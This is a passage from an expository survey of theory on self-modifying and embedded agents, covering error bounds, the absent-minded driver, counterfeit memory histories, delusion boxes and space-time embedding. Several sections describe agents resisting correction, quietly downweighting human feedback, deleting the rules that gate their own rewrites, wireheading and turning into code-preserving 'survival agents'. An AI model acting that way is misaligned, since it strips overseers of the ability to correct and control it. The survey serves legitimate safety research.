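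An agent may instead choose perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge. Tětek and colleagues prove that the resulting losses do not grow over time. The agent is a perfect realistic agent relative to its own beliefs, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies, and it rejects any successor that it expects to do worse. Its later versions therefore repeat the same mistakes without making bigger ones.

If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most

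2ε/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 appears because the agent can overrate one action and underrate another. For example, two actions might have true utilities of 1 and 0.98, while the agent rates both at 0.99. If it always takes the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total with γ = 0.99.

If the agent's beliefs are wrong, so that at each step the probability it gives to any event is off by at most ε, it loses at most

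2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on lost utility is 99.5 out of a possible 100. Small errors in belief add up when the agent looks ahead, so an error of 1% per step can become an error of 63% about what will have happened after 100 steps. The true worst case may be smaller than the bound, but it is at least half as large. Tětek and colleagues describe an environment where the agent gets a utility of 1 per step until something goes wrong, and 0 from then on. One action is safe and the other has a 2% risk at each step, but the agent believes that both have a 1% risk. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of its possible utility.

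An agent may also discount too heavily. If its discount factor is γ and the correct one is γ*, the maximum loss is approximately

(2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*),

where k is the number of steps in which the agent's own discount weight falls by half. Suppose γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99. The agent then prefers a utility of 1 for seven steps and nothing afterwards (worth 5.2 to the agent) to nothing for seven steps and 1 per step afterwards (worth 4.8). With the correct discount factor, these plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

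The table gives the maximum loss for each type of error, out of a possible 100:

| Error | Step 1 | Step 501 | Step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions: ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Utility: ε = 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Belief: ε = 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Discounting: 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with inaccurate knowledge than for those that choose imperfectly. This is true of the harm that self-modification adds, but for the first few hundred steps, an error in belief can be far more harmful overall than an error in choice. If an agent has several types of error at once, the bounds for each type add up.

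Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 slows the growth of losses from decision errors. But it also raises the maximum loss that a belief error of 0.01 can cause, from 17% of the achievable utility to 99.5%.

### What the result assumes

The growing bound describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical ε-optimizer deteriorates like this, and the agent in their example looks almost designed to fail. For random errors in utility and belief, they find examples where the average loss is within a constant factor of the worst case. They have no such result for decision errors, which could well be much less harmful if they were random and rarely large.

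The agent in the model can also turn itself into any program at any step, and nobody outside can correct it. A real agent may have fewer options, although Tětek and colleagues suspect that one with enough influence over its surroundings could eventually rewrite itself in almost any way. People who monitor an agent could intervene long before step 918, but Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may resist them.

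Most importantly for agents with limited resources, Tětek and colleagues assume a value of ε rather than deriving it from the time limit t or the memory limit l. A higher t would presumably reduce ε, but the theorem does not show by how much. Even if doubling t halved ε, this would postpone the ceiling by only 69 steps when γ = 0.99. The model also does not count the time the agent needs to compare successors or the memory it needs to store them.

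Knowing its own ε would not necessarily help the agent. It could try to be more careful about rewriting itself, but Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Why there can still be a best program

These results do not contradict Orseau and Ring's definition, by which some program is the best for any given t and l. The definition ranks programs by their total value over the whole future, so an agent's own decision errors do not affect which program is best. If one program earns 1 per step for 917 steps and then nothing, and another that fits within the limits earns 1 per step forever, their discounted values are 99.99 and 100. The definition ranks the second program higher, even though the difference is only 0.01.

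A designer who can only estimate these values to within 0.01 might choose the other one, and would then be in the same position as an ε-optimizer at step 1. The existence of a best program does not help much, because some programs that are nearly as good at the start may later fail completely.

Even the best program may perform worse over time. If every program that works well after step 918 needs extra code, and this code takes up memory that the agent needs earlier, the best choice may be to leave the code out and perform worse later. This decline would come from the machine's limited memory rather than a mistake by the agent. The Gödel machine's proof requirement rules out mistaken rewrites if its axioms are true, but an agent with a deadline may not find the proofs in time.

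### Rewrites that make learning unreliable

A rewrite can also look like an improvement because the agent has too little evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* calls this the tension between utility and learning. An agent may change itself to do better on the examples it has seen, and in the process lose any guarantee that it will do well on new ones.

The paper measures a learner's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the available predictors can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose an agent classifies numbers by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive or negative. The VC dimension is then d + 1. With polynomials of degree 19, the agent can therefore fit any answers to 20 examples, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. If the agent judges itself by its fit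 and each increase in degree improves that fit, it may keep raising the degree forever.

The paper's main theorem implies that the limit on capacity must cover all the predictors the agent could reach, taken together, not just each version separately. For example, a single predictor has a capacity of 0, but an agent that holds one predictor at a time and is free to replace it with any other can fit anything through its choice of replacement.

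An agent with l bits of memory can reach at most 2^l predictors, so the VC dimension of that set is at most l. This limit is useful when l = 1,000, but for a gigabyte of memory it is 8 billion, and the guarantee may require billions of examples. The paper also proves that too little memory can prevent learning. A learner can solve some problems on an ordinary idealised computer but not after switching to a machine with a fixed, finite memory, even though the specified family of predictors stays the same.

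The paper proposes a rule with two conditions, called Two-Gate, for accepting a rewrite:

1. The new version does better on a separate set of test examples, by a margin that exceeds the possible measurement error.
2. All its predictors belong to a family with limited capacity, which the designers fixed before they saw the test examples.

Suppose measured error rates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, and the designers want each rewrite to reduce the true error rate by at least 1 point. The two measurements could be off in opposite directions, so the new version's measured error rate must be at least 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points lower than the old one's. With high probability, every accepted rewrite is then a real improvement. If the agent starts with an error rate of 20% and the best predictor in the family has 5%, it can accept at most 15 rewrites. Errors cannot build up as they do for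 an ε-optimizer, although the agent may reject many useful changes.

These guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. An agent that acts in the world influences what it sees next, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The paper's strongest negative result, that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn, also requires a utility function that rewards extra capacity for its own sake. Without this reward, the agent may or may not lose its guarantee. Even if it does, it can still learn well, as large neural networks often do without such guarantees.

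### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply these ideas to how people correct agents. They call an agent teachable if it can still learn from corrections after any rewrite it is allowed to make. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction to keep its utility function, whereas Wang and colleagues describe an agent that accepts corrections but no longer learns much from them. For example, it might gradually reduce the weight of human feedback in its learning rule because this feedback lowers its reward. It could then pass every test of its present behaviour and still be almost impossible to correct later.

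Wang and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence for this, and they present it only as an illustration. They trained one learner up to a fixed limit and let another continue beyond it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. After the same corrective training, the first learner gained 0.0050 on new examples and the second 0.0044. The reported uncertainties are larger than both differences, and neither learner rewrote itself.

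*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) is about harnesses, the code and tools around a language model. It limits the chance of accepting bad changes over a whole run, rather than for each change separately. In one variant, the system accepts a change only if tests indicate that it raises the expected reward by some minimum amount. With a minimum of 0.02, ten accepted changes raise the expected reward by at least 0.2, provided that the tasks keep coming from the same distribution and the tests are right about each accepted change. The minimum also limits further progress, because the reward cannot exceed 1 and a system that already earns more than 0.98 can accept no more changes.

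*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites the capacity theorem to explain why a better harness cannot make up for a language model that is too weak. This goes beyond what the theorem covers, which is agents that can reach too many predictors, not too few.

Rules such as Two-Gate work only if the agent cannot change them. If the rule is stored in the same writable memory as the rest of the agent's code, a single rewrite can delete it. An agent that gains utility by accepting more rewrites has a reason to weaken the rule that blocks them. Wang and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule from outside the agent or in hardware, or requiring changes to the rule to pass the rule itself, but they acknowledge that each option has limits.

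## Memory that is too small or can be altered

The agents in the last section could rewrite themselves badly, but every version still received a complete and accurate history. A real agent may have forgotten part of its history for lack of space, or the environment may have altered its memory. Forgetting leaves an agent unsure which of several situations it is in, while alteration can make it certain of something false.

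### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates forgetting with a driver going home from a bar at night. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and passing both means a night in a motel (1). The two exits look the same, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first.

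A fixed rule must prescribe the same action at both exits. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so the best fixed choice earns 1. But suppose the driver makes a fresh random choice at each exit and continues with probability p. The driver then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.25. The maximum without memory is 4/3, which the driver gets by continuing past each exit with probability 2/3. With one reliable bit of memory, the driver could record having passed an exit and would always get 4.

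Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue" would not help, since it only averages their payoffs of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh random choices can beat every fixed rule only if the agent is absent-minded, that is, if it can face the same situation twice in one run without noticing. Without absent-mindedness, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability, so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. The driver uses the same probability p twice, so the payoff is a curve that can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1. Random choices therefore help the agent with two buttons but not the one that has to remember two bits.

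An agent with limited memory must eventually become absent-minded, meaning unable to tell whether it has faced the same decision before, if its observations never change, because its memory has only finitely many possible states. Separate copies of one program can also be absent-minded. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones with no contact between them. If the system followed a deterministic rule, every user would see the same content and the designers would learn little, so it should choose at random.

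Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much an agent loses by forgetting as its payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. For the driver, this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. They prove that if a single agent acts optimally, the loss comes only from absent-mindedness and chance events outside the agent. When other agents are involved, forgetting can be useful. In one example, an investment bot can't tell whether a customer's free trial is over. Cheating during the trial would end the relationship, so the bot always stays honest and the customer can trust it. With perfect recall, it would cheat right after the trial, and the customer, expecting this, would leave at once.

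Forgetting also makes the designer's task harder. If an agent has perfect recall, a known algorithm finds its best strategy in polynomial time. Without perfect recall, as Tewolde and colleagues explain, even deciding whether a given payoff is achievable is NP-hard, so no algorithm is always fast unless P = NP. The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough, according to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On the paper's 61 test problems, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum solved only tiny cases. Other methods handled much larger ones, but they look only for strategies that no one-off change of action would improve. The best program for a small memory can therefore be hard to find even if the designer knows the environment exactly.

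### A rewrite that always looks like an improvement

Suppose the driver plans to continue at both exits. The driver was certain to reach an exit, so arriving at one brings no new information. But the driver now thinks this exit is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while the plan is worth only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver wants to abandon the best plan although neither the facts nor the driver's preferences have changed.

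Letting the driver choose randomly doesn't remove the problem. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, restates the problem as a decision about self-modification. A program makes the driver's choices, and at each exit the driver may replace it with one that continues with a different probability from then on.

For example, suppose the present program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. The driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, and so believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first. If the driver assumes that any earlier offer was declined, the two options have these values:

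- Keeping the program is worth 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6.
- Replacing it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

The driver therefore accepts. But a driver who reasons this way always accepts at the first exit, and earns 1 on average instead of 4/3. The only program the driver would never have a reason to replace exits with probability 5/9, and it earns only 1.19 on average.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can choose only the action there and must take the choice at the other exit as given. If the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, exiting and continuing now are both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this assumption is plausible but not the only one possible. The assumption fits a self-modifying agent poorly, because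 such an agent can install a program that also controls its later actions.

Both sides agree that the best plan to choose in advance is to continue with probability 2/3. Orseau and Ring's definition of the best program avoids the problem by having the designer choose the program once, before the first step. An agent with a poor memory that keeps re-evaluating its own program may do worse than one that never re-evaluates it.

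### Detecting a counterfeit history

In their 2012 paper on memory, Orseau and Ring consider alteration after forgetting. They place the agent's memory inside the environment but assume that its code is safe. After each action, the environment outputs the agent's entire next memory, which looks like a history but may be false. The history is counterfeit if the number of recorded steps has ever been wrong, or if the environment has ever changed an existing entry. The agent assumes its memory is accurate and acts on whatever it contains.

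Orseau and Ring prove that an agent with a deterministic policy can recognise some counterfeit histories. The agent recalculates what it would have done after each recorded observation and compares the results with the recorded actions. If its policy is to repeat the last observation, and its memory contains the observation 0 followed by the action 1, the history must be counterfeit.

They also prove that an environment can pass this test and still make a number of changes proportional to the time elapsed. For example:

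1. The environment lets the history grow honestly for 10 steps.
2. It deletes the last 5 steps and changes the last remaining observation.
3. It lets the agent continue from there, and repeats the procedure.

After 1,000 steps, the environment has made about 100 changes and the agent remembers only about 500 steps. Every recorded action is one the agent would take after the recorded observations, so nothing looks wrong. The environment has also observed how the agent responds to situations the agent no longer remembers, like an interrogator repeating an interview with someone who forgets each attempt.

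An agent with a reliable clock could detect this trick, because the history would be too short. The environment would then have to substitute a different history of the right length, which generally requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring compare three agents with unlimited computation.

A prediction-seeking agent receives utility for predicting its next observation correctly. Suppose one environment always shows 0 and another always shows 1. In either, the agent makes a limited number of errors and then predicts perfectly, and a program can compute its behaviour from then on. A third environment can store the agent's early actions in both cases and calculate the later ones. It can then switch the agent's memory at every step between a long history of zeros and an equally long history of ones, and both will pass the test.

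A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI is vulnerable to the same trick, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Adding exploration can help it learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its candidate environments at random and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, the agent must spend an ever larger share of its time collecting rewards rather than exploring. If the environment can predict when the agent won't be exploring, it can make its changes then.

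A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, as quickly as it can. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can keep predicting the agent's actions. If one could, the agent might never discover a difference between two candidates, because the difference would appear only after an action it never takes. That would conflict with earlier work showing that this agent eventually learns its environment. They conclude that the agent could fail to notice only finitely many changes. They admit a gap in the argument, because an environment might be able to turn one valid history into another by a simple transformation, without predicting anything.

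| Agent | Reliable clock? | Changes that can go undetected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic agent | No | Proportional to elapsed time | Proved |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Unlimited | Argued |
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Unlimited | Argued |
| Knowledge-seeking | Yes | Finitely many | Argued, with a gap |

The knowledge-seeking agent's advantage depends on the agent being incomputable. A deterministic agent with a time limit t and a memory limit l is an ordinary program, so an environment with more computing power can run a copy of it and generate any number of false histories that pass the test.

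### An environment that defeats every deterministic agent

Orseau and Ring also prove that some environments reward only agents that choose at random. Their example works as follows:

1. After the first action, the environment gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to a fixed content, which we can call "blank".
2. It records the agent's second action, gives no reward and sets the memory to "blank" again.
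3. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the second one, and sets the memory to a content that shows this reward. Otherwise it gives 0 and sets the memory to "blank".

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is blank. It therefore repeats its second action forever and earns 0, however intelligent it is. With two actions, an agent that chooses between them uniformly at random earns 1/2 per step on average. The paper gives the general average as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, but the construction implies

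1 − 1/|A|,

because only one of the |A| actions goes unrewarded. The formulas agree for two actions, but with ten actions the average is 0.9 rather than 0.1. The theorem holds either way.

Some agents do better here than the uniformly random one. Suppose the two actions are left and right, and an agent goes right 99% of the time when its memory is blank and always goes left when its memory shows a reward. Its second action is almost certainly right. Sooner or later it goes left by chance, receives a reward, and then goes left forever. Including the 1% of cases where its second action is left, its long-run average reward is about 0.995, which is nearly the maximum.

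The randomness has to come from outside the agent's memory. An ordinary pseudorandom generator calculates each number from a stored state, so if the environment keeps resetting that state, the generator produces the same number every time. A reliable counter would also work, since it would let the agent alternate between left and right and earn 1/2. Like the driver, the agent needs randomness because it can't keep track of where it is.

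### Guessing the past from the present memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false needs some other way to judge its situation. Orseau and Ring consider an agent that has only its present memory m and knows neither the time nor what came before. They begin with an agent that takes no actions. Each candidate environment q has a prior weight w_q, and the probability of finding m in memory at some unknown time is

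ρ*(m) = Σ w_q · (sum of γₜ over all steps t at which q produces m) / Γ.

Here γₜ is the discount weight of step t, and Γ is the sum of the weights. Without discounting, the sum could be infinite.

For example, suppose that environments A and B have equal prior weights and the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A produces m at every step, while B produces it only at the third step. A then contributes 1 and B contributes 1/8, so an agent that finds m in its memory should believe that it is in A with probability 8/9.

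The formula gives more weight to early steps. This is a choice, and the driver's case shows how much such choices matter. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, counting every visit equally gives a probability of 3/5 of being at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides each complete journey's probability equally among the exits it reaches, which gives 2/3. Discount weights that halve at each step would give 3/4. They have no firm view on which rule is right.

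Tewolde and colleagues show that the answer depends partly on how the agent uses its belief. They study two combinations of a belief rule and a decision rule. In the first, the agent counts every visit and assumes that changing its action affects only the present visit. In the second, it gives a journey no extra weight for containing more visits, and assumes that any change also applies on every visit it can't tell apart from this one. Under either combination, an agent following the best plan made in advance has no reason to depart from it.

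The calculation becomes circular once the agent's own actions matter. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do at the next step, when it will have a new memory. It will no longer know which memory came before, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led to the new one and what it would have done with each. Each of those choices depends on the same kind of calculation. AIXI does not have this problem because it knows its past and only has to work out the future.

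Orseau and Ring's way out is to ignore the agent's policy and treat all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. With |A| actions, each sequence of length t gets a share of 1/|A|ᵗ:

ρ*(m) = Σ w_q · γₜ / (Γ · |A|ᵗ),

where the sum includes every combination of an environment, a time and an action sequence that produces m.

They compare a "copycat" environment, which writes the agent's own actions into its memory, with a "static" environment, which always produces the same fixed memory. Suppose there are two actions and the agent finds a random-looking string of 20 bits in its memory. The static environment needs a program of about 20 bits to specify the string, so it contributes about 2^(−20). The copycat's program might be only 10 bits long, but just one of the 2^20 possible action sequences produces this string, and only at step 20. With discount weights that halve at each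 step, the copycat contributes 2^(−10) × 2^(−20) × 2^(−20) = 2^(−50). The agent would therefore consider the static environment about a billion times more likely. Discount weights that fall more slowly would narrow this gap.

Treating the agent's actions as random also discards useful information. If an agent's policy is always to output 1, a memory of twenty 1s is what the copycat would produce. Yet the formula gives those actions a probability of about one in a million. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes later versions of AIXI that hold beliefs about their own policy, and such beliefs might replace the equal shares. But these agents still receive their complete, true history, so this would not solve the problem of an unknown past. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

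### When the agent's own program may have changed

Self-modification makes the test for counterfeit histories less reliable. If the memory shows that the agent went left at step 10, but its present program would have gone right, the record may be false, or an earlier version of the program may have gone left. The agent could keep a log of its programs and check each action against the version running at the time, but the log takes up memory and is as easy to alter as the rest. Orseau and Ring leave open what happens if the environment can change the agent's code as well as its memory.

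They also leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its past. If the policy is to go left 90% of the time, no single recorded action can prove the record false. A record with only 50 lefts in 100 actions would be very suspicious, but a forger who knows the policy can draw false actions from the same distribution. The two theorems therefore favor different policies, since recalculating past actions requires a deterministic policy, while some environments reward only a random one.

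Cryptography offers a partial answer that does not depend on the agent's policy. A memory checker uses a small trusted memory to detect changes in a large untrusted one. One method calculates short fingerprints of the stored data and arranges them in a tree, where each covers the two below it. The trusted memory holds only the top fingerprint. To check one entry among a billion, the agent follows about 30 levels of the tree. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa prove in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that no method can do much better unless the trusted memory is nearly as large as the untrusted one. These efficient methods also assume that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and that the forger has limited computing power. Without those assumptions, a checker with 1,000 trusted bits would need on the order of a million reads for each access to a billion-bit memory.

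If each check took 30 operations, an agent limited to t = 1,000 operations per interaction step could make at most 33 checked accesses in a step. A checker also can't restore what the forger changed, and the agent must preserve both the checker and the top fingerprint whenever it rewrites itself. The method fails completely in Orseau and Ring's model, because the environment controls the whole memory and no part of it can be trusted.

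Experiments on language models offer some evidence about altered memory. A model writes text piece by piece, usually with some randomness, and chooses each piece after reading its own earlier output, which whoever runs the model can edit. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced each "the" that a model wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still answering. Across 19 models, fewer than 0.1% of the affected replies stated that a word had been switched, although all the models became less certain of their next words. In some replies, the model explained the odd word as a typing error or a joke. The models in this experiment chose their words deterministically, so recalculating their choices would have exposed every substitution.

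Models detect inserted text more often if someone asks them about it directly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences and then asked whether the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never denied writing unaltered text. With the most effective prompts, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. But when shown records of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful work, along with the work of other models.

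*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examines how one model, Llama-3.1-70B, makes this judgement. While reading a question, the model stores a representation of the topic it intends to write about, and it later compares its apparent answer with this stored intention. The check therefore relies on a second memory, which can also be altered. When the experimenters overwrote the intention to match inserted text, they suppressed the detection. When they overwrote it so that it no longer matched the model's genuine answer, the model reported tampering that had not happened.

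## When the environment carries out the agent's computation

The environment in the last section could falsify an agent's memory, but it could not change the program that chose the actions or the computer that ran it. Orseau and Ring's definition of the best self-modifying program similarly assumes that the limits t and l stay the same whatever happens in the environment. These assumptions may not hold for a physical computer. It may overheat and slow down, a technician may install a faster processor, and a rival may read its code or measure its power use.

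An embedded agent is one whose code, memory or computation is part of the environment it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and doesn't have to worry that the game will change the player's brain. An embedded agent has no such clear channels. It is also smaller than its environment, so it can't store even one completely accurate model of it. It is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, so whatever can break or rearrange those parts can change the agent.

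### Code that the environment can read and write

In 2011, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code in the environment but left the computer that runs it outside. At each interaction step, the agent outputs an action and the code it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may be different, so the environment can damage the agent. An infinitely fast computer then runs this code, so the agent never runs out of time.

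Ring and Orseau combined this danger with a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. A robot that can rewire its own camera has one. If nothing threatens its code, a reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It starts doing so, at the latest, when its probability that a box exists exceeds

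1/(2 − r),

where r is the reward per step it expects without using the box. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

Once the environment can change the code, the same agent can lose its reward. Suppose its code can only be the original, which always sets the box to show a reward of 1, or a simpleton, which sets it to show 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact. The best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like a "survival agent", whose only goal is to preserve its own code, and the task its designers meant to reward no longer affects what it does.

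This argument assumes that the agent knows its environment and that the box changes only the reward, so the agent can still see dangers coming. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but they present most of their results as arguments rather than proofs.

The goal of surviving can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

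A prediction-seeking agent can use the box to show itself a perfectly predictable sequence, but this blinds it to threats. An agent with a specific goal might first look for somewhere safe and then use the box to make the goal appear achieved. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from false observations it produces itself. It still has to protect its code, but intact code alone gives it no utility, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the most suitable design for a world where agents have many opportunities to deceive themselves.

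### Space embedding

Orseau and Ring extended this model twice in 2012. In the first extension, space embedding, the environment can rewrite the agent's memory as well as its code. The current program πₖ proposes a successor π′, and the environment decides on the actual successor πₖ₊₁. If h is everything that has happened so far, the value of the program is

V(πₖ, h) = Σ πₖ(π′) · Σ ρ(πₖ₊₁ | h π′) · [γₖ · u(h π′ πₖ₊₁) + V(πₖ₊₁, h π′ πₖ₊₁)].

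The first sum runs over the possible proposals and the second over the programs that the environment may install in response. As before, ρ is the prior, u the utility and γₖ the weight of step k. The environment can read an action from the proposal and write an observation into the next program, so the formula has no separate actions or observations.

The risk of damage can change which successor is best. For example, a fast program might earn 10 if nothing damages it, but have a 30% chance of being ruined before it earns anything. A sturdier program might earn 8 and have a 5% chance of being ruined. If the code is protected, the agent should choose the fast program. With space embedding, the sturdy program is better, because its expected earnings are 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, compared with 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the fast one.

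Outside changes may also improve the agent. A space-embedded agent can predict that its designers will give it new sensors or more efficient code, and plan for this. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle. A designer could let a Gödel machine accept new code from outside if the code came with a proof of improvement, but this would cover only one restricted kind of outside change.

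The computer is still outside the environment and has unlimited computing power. A space-embedded agent could even run an incomputable program like AIXI, and the environment would not change until the result was ready.

### Space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring's second extension, space-time embedding, removes the outside computer. The environment now runs the agent's program as part of its own activity. Proposing a successor is no longer a separate stage, because the calculation that produces the proposal is itself an event in the environment. Only a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on remains, and its value is

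V(π₁…πₖ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₖ | π₁…πₖ₋₁) · [γₖ · u(π₁…πₖ) + V(π₁…πₖ)].

The sum runs over every program πₖ that could come next. For each one, the formula multiplies its probability by its weighted utility at this step plus the value of everything that follows. The best agent is

π* = arg max V(π₁),

where π₁ can be any program of at most l bits.

One can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other, and it doesn't have to finish the agent's calculation before it continues with the rest of the world.

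The definition therefore no longer includes the time limit t. The environment now determines how much the agent can calculate before the situation changes. The agent gets less done if a fan fails and the processor slows down, and more done if it earns money and buys a faster processor. The earlier definition could not represent either event because t was the same at every step. It also needed default values for programs that ran out of time, whereas here an unfinished calculation remains on the tape.

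The memory limit l applies only to the first program. Without it, the best first program might be infinitely long, because the designers know nothing about the environment and could always benefit from preparing for one more possibility. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. Hibbard notes that a finite universe makes even this limit unnecessary. From the second step on, the program can be any length that fits in the environment. An agent with l = 1,000 could copy itself onto a disk and grow to a million bits, or lose half its code in an accident.

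| Model | Code | Memory | Computer | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best self-modifying program | Protected | Protected | Outside | t and l at every step |
| Altered memory | Protected | In the environment | Outside, unlimited | None |
| Altered code (2011) | In the environment | Protected | Outside, unlimited | None |
| Space embedding | In the environment | In the environment | Outside, unlimited | None |
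| Space-time embedding | In the environment | In the environment | Part of the environment | l for the first program |

### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate space-time embedding with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same simple rule. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The first program π₁ is the initial state of a square of l cells. The surrounding cells can be in any state.

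The square contains a pattern called the agent's heart. The utility is 1 at every step while the heart exists and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside the square and destroy the heart. The best first program maximizes the expected number of steps its heart survives. If l is large enough, this program may have to detect gliders, learn where they come from and find ways to stop or avoid them.

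For example, let l = 10,000, which gives a square of 100 × 100 cells, with a heart of 10 × 10 cells in the middle. There are 45 cells between the heart and each edge. Influence can spread by at most one cell per step, so nothing outside the square can affect the heart for the first 45 steps. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes about 180 steps to cross the gap if nothing blocks it. If the agent's machinery needs 300 steps to detect the glider and respond, the glider destroys the heart first, so the agent has a time limit even though nobody set a value for t.

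The machinery can be dangerous too, because it consists of the same cells as the rest of the world. Suppose a heart on its own has a 1% chance of being hit at each step, so it survives for 100 steps on average. A defence system reduces this chance to 0.1%, but in 20% of cases its moving parts destroy the heart as soon as the system starts. With the defence, the heart survives for an average of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 steps, so the designer should include it.

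As under the earlier definition, the best program need not calculate utilities and may just react to gliders. Orseau and Ring observe that, in this framework, the programmers make the only genuine choice when they select π₁, since the environment's rules determine everything the agent does afterwards, but the programmers are also part of the environment.

After a few steps, it may be hard to tell where the agent ends. The heart could drift out of its original square, and parts of the defence system could spread across the grid. Orseau and Ring therefore treat πₖ after the first steps as the part of the world that the utility function examines. That part could be the whole grid, for instance if the utility depended on the total number of live cells. We can use the definition to state the question of which cells belong to the agent, but not to answer it.

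### Why no agent can match every other

When the environment can read an agent's code, it can reward the code rather than the behaviour. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent π, there is an environment that always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Such an environment only has to compare two texts and remember which program the agent started with. Without that memory, π could escape the reward of 0 by adding an instruction that does nothing. Intelligence doesn't help, because no action changes the reward, so a program can earn 0 forever while an almost identical copy earns 1.

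There can still be a best agent on average. An environment that singles out π must contain a description of π in its program. If the shortest description has 1,000 bits, a universal prior gives that environment a weight of at most roughly 2^(−1,000). An equally simple environment rewards only π, which roughly cancels the effect. The result rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but it has little bearing on the environments an agent is likely to encounter.

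### The Precommitment game

Nate Soares devised two games in which an intelligent agent fails for more ordinary reasons. In both, someone has built AIXItl as a physical machine with enough computing power to run it.

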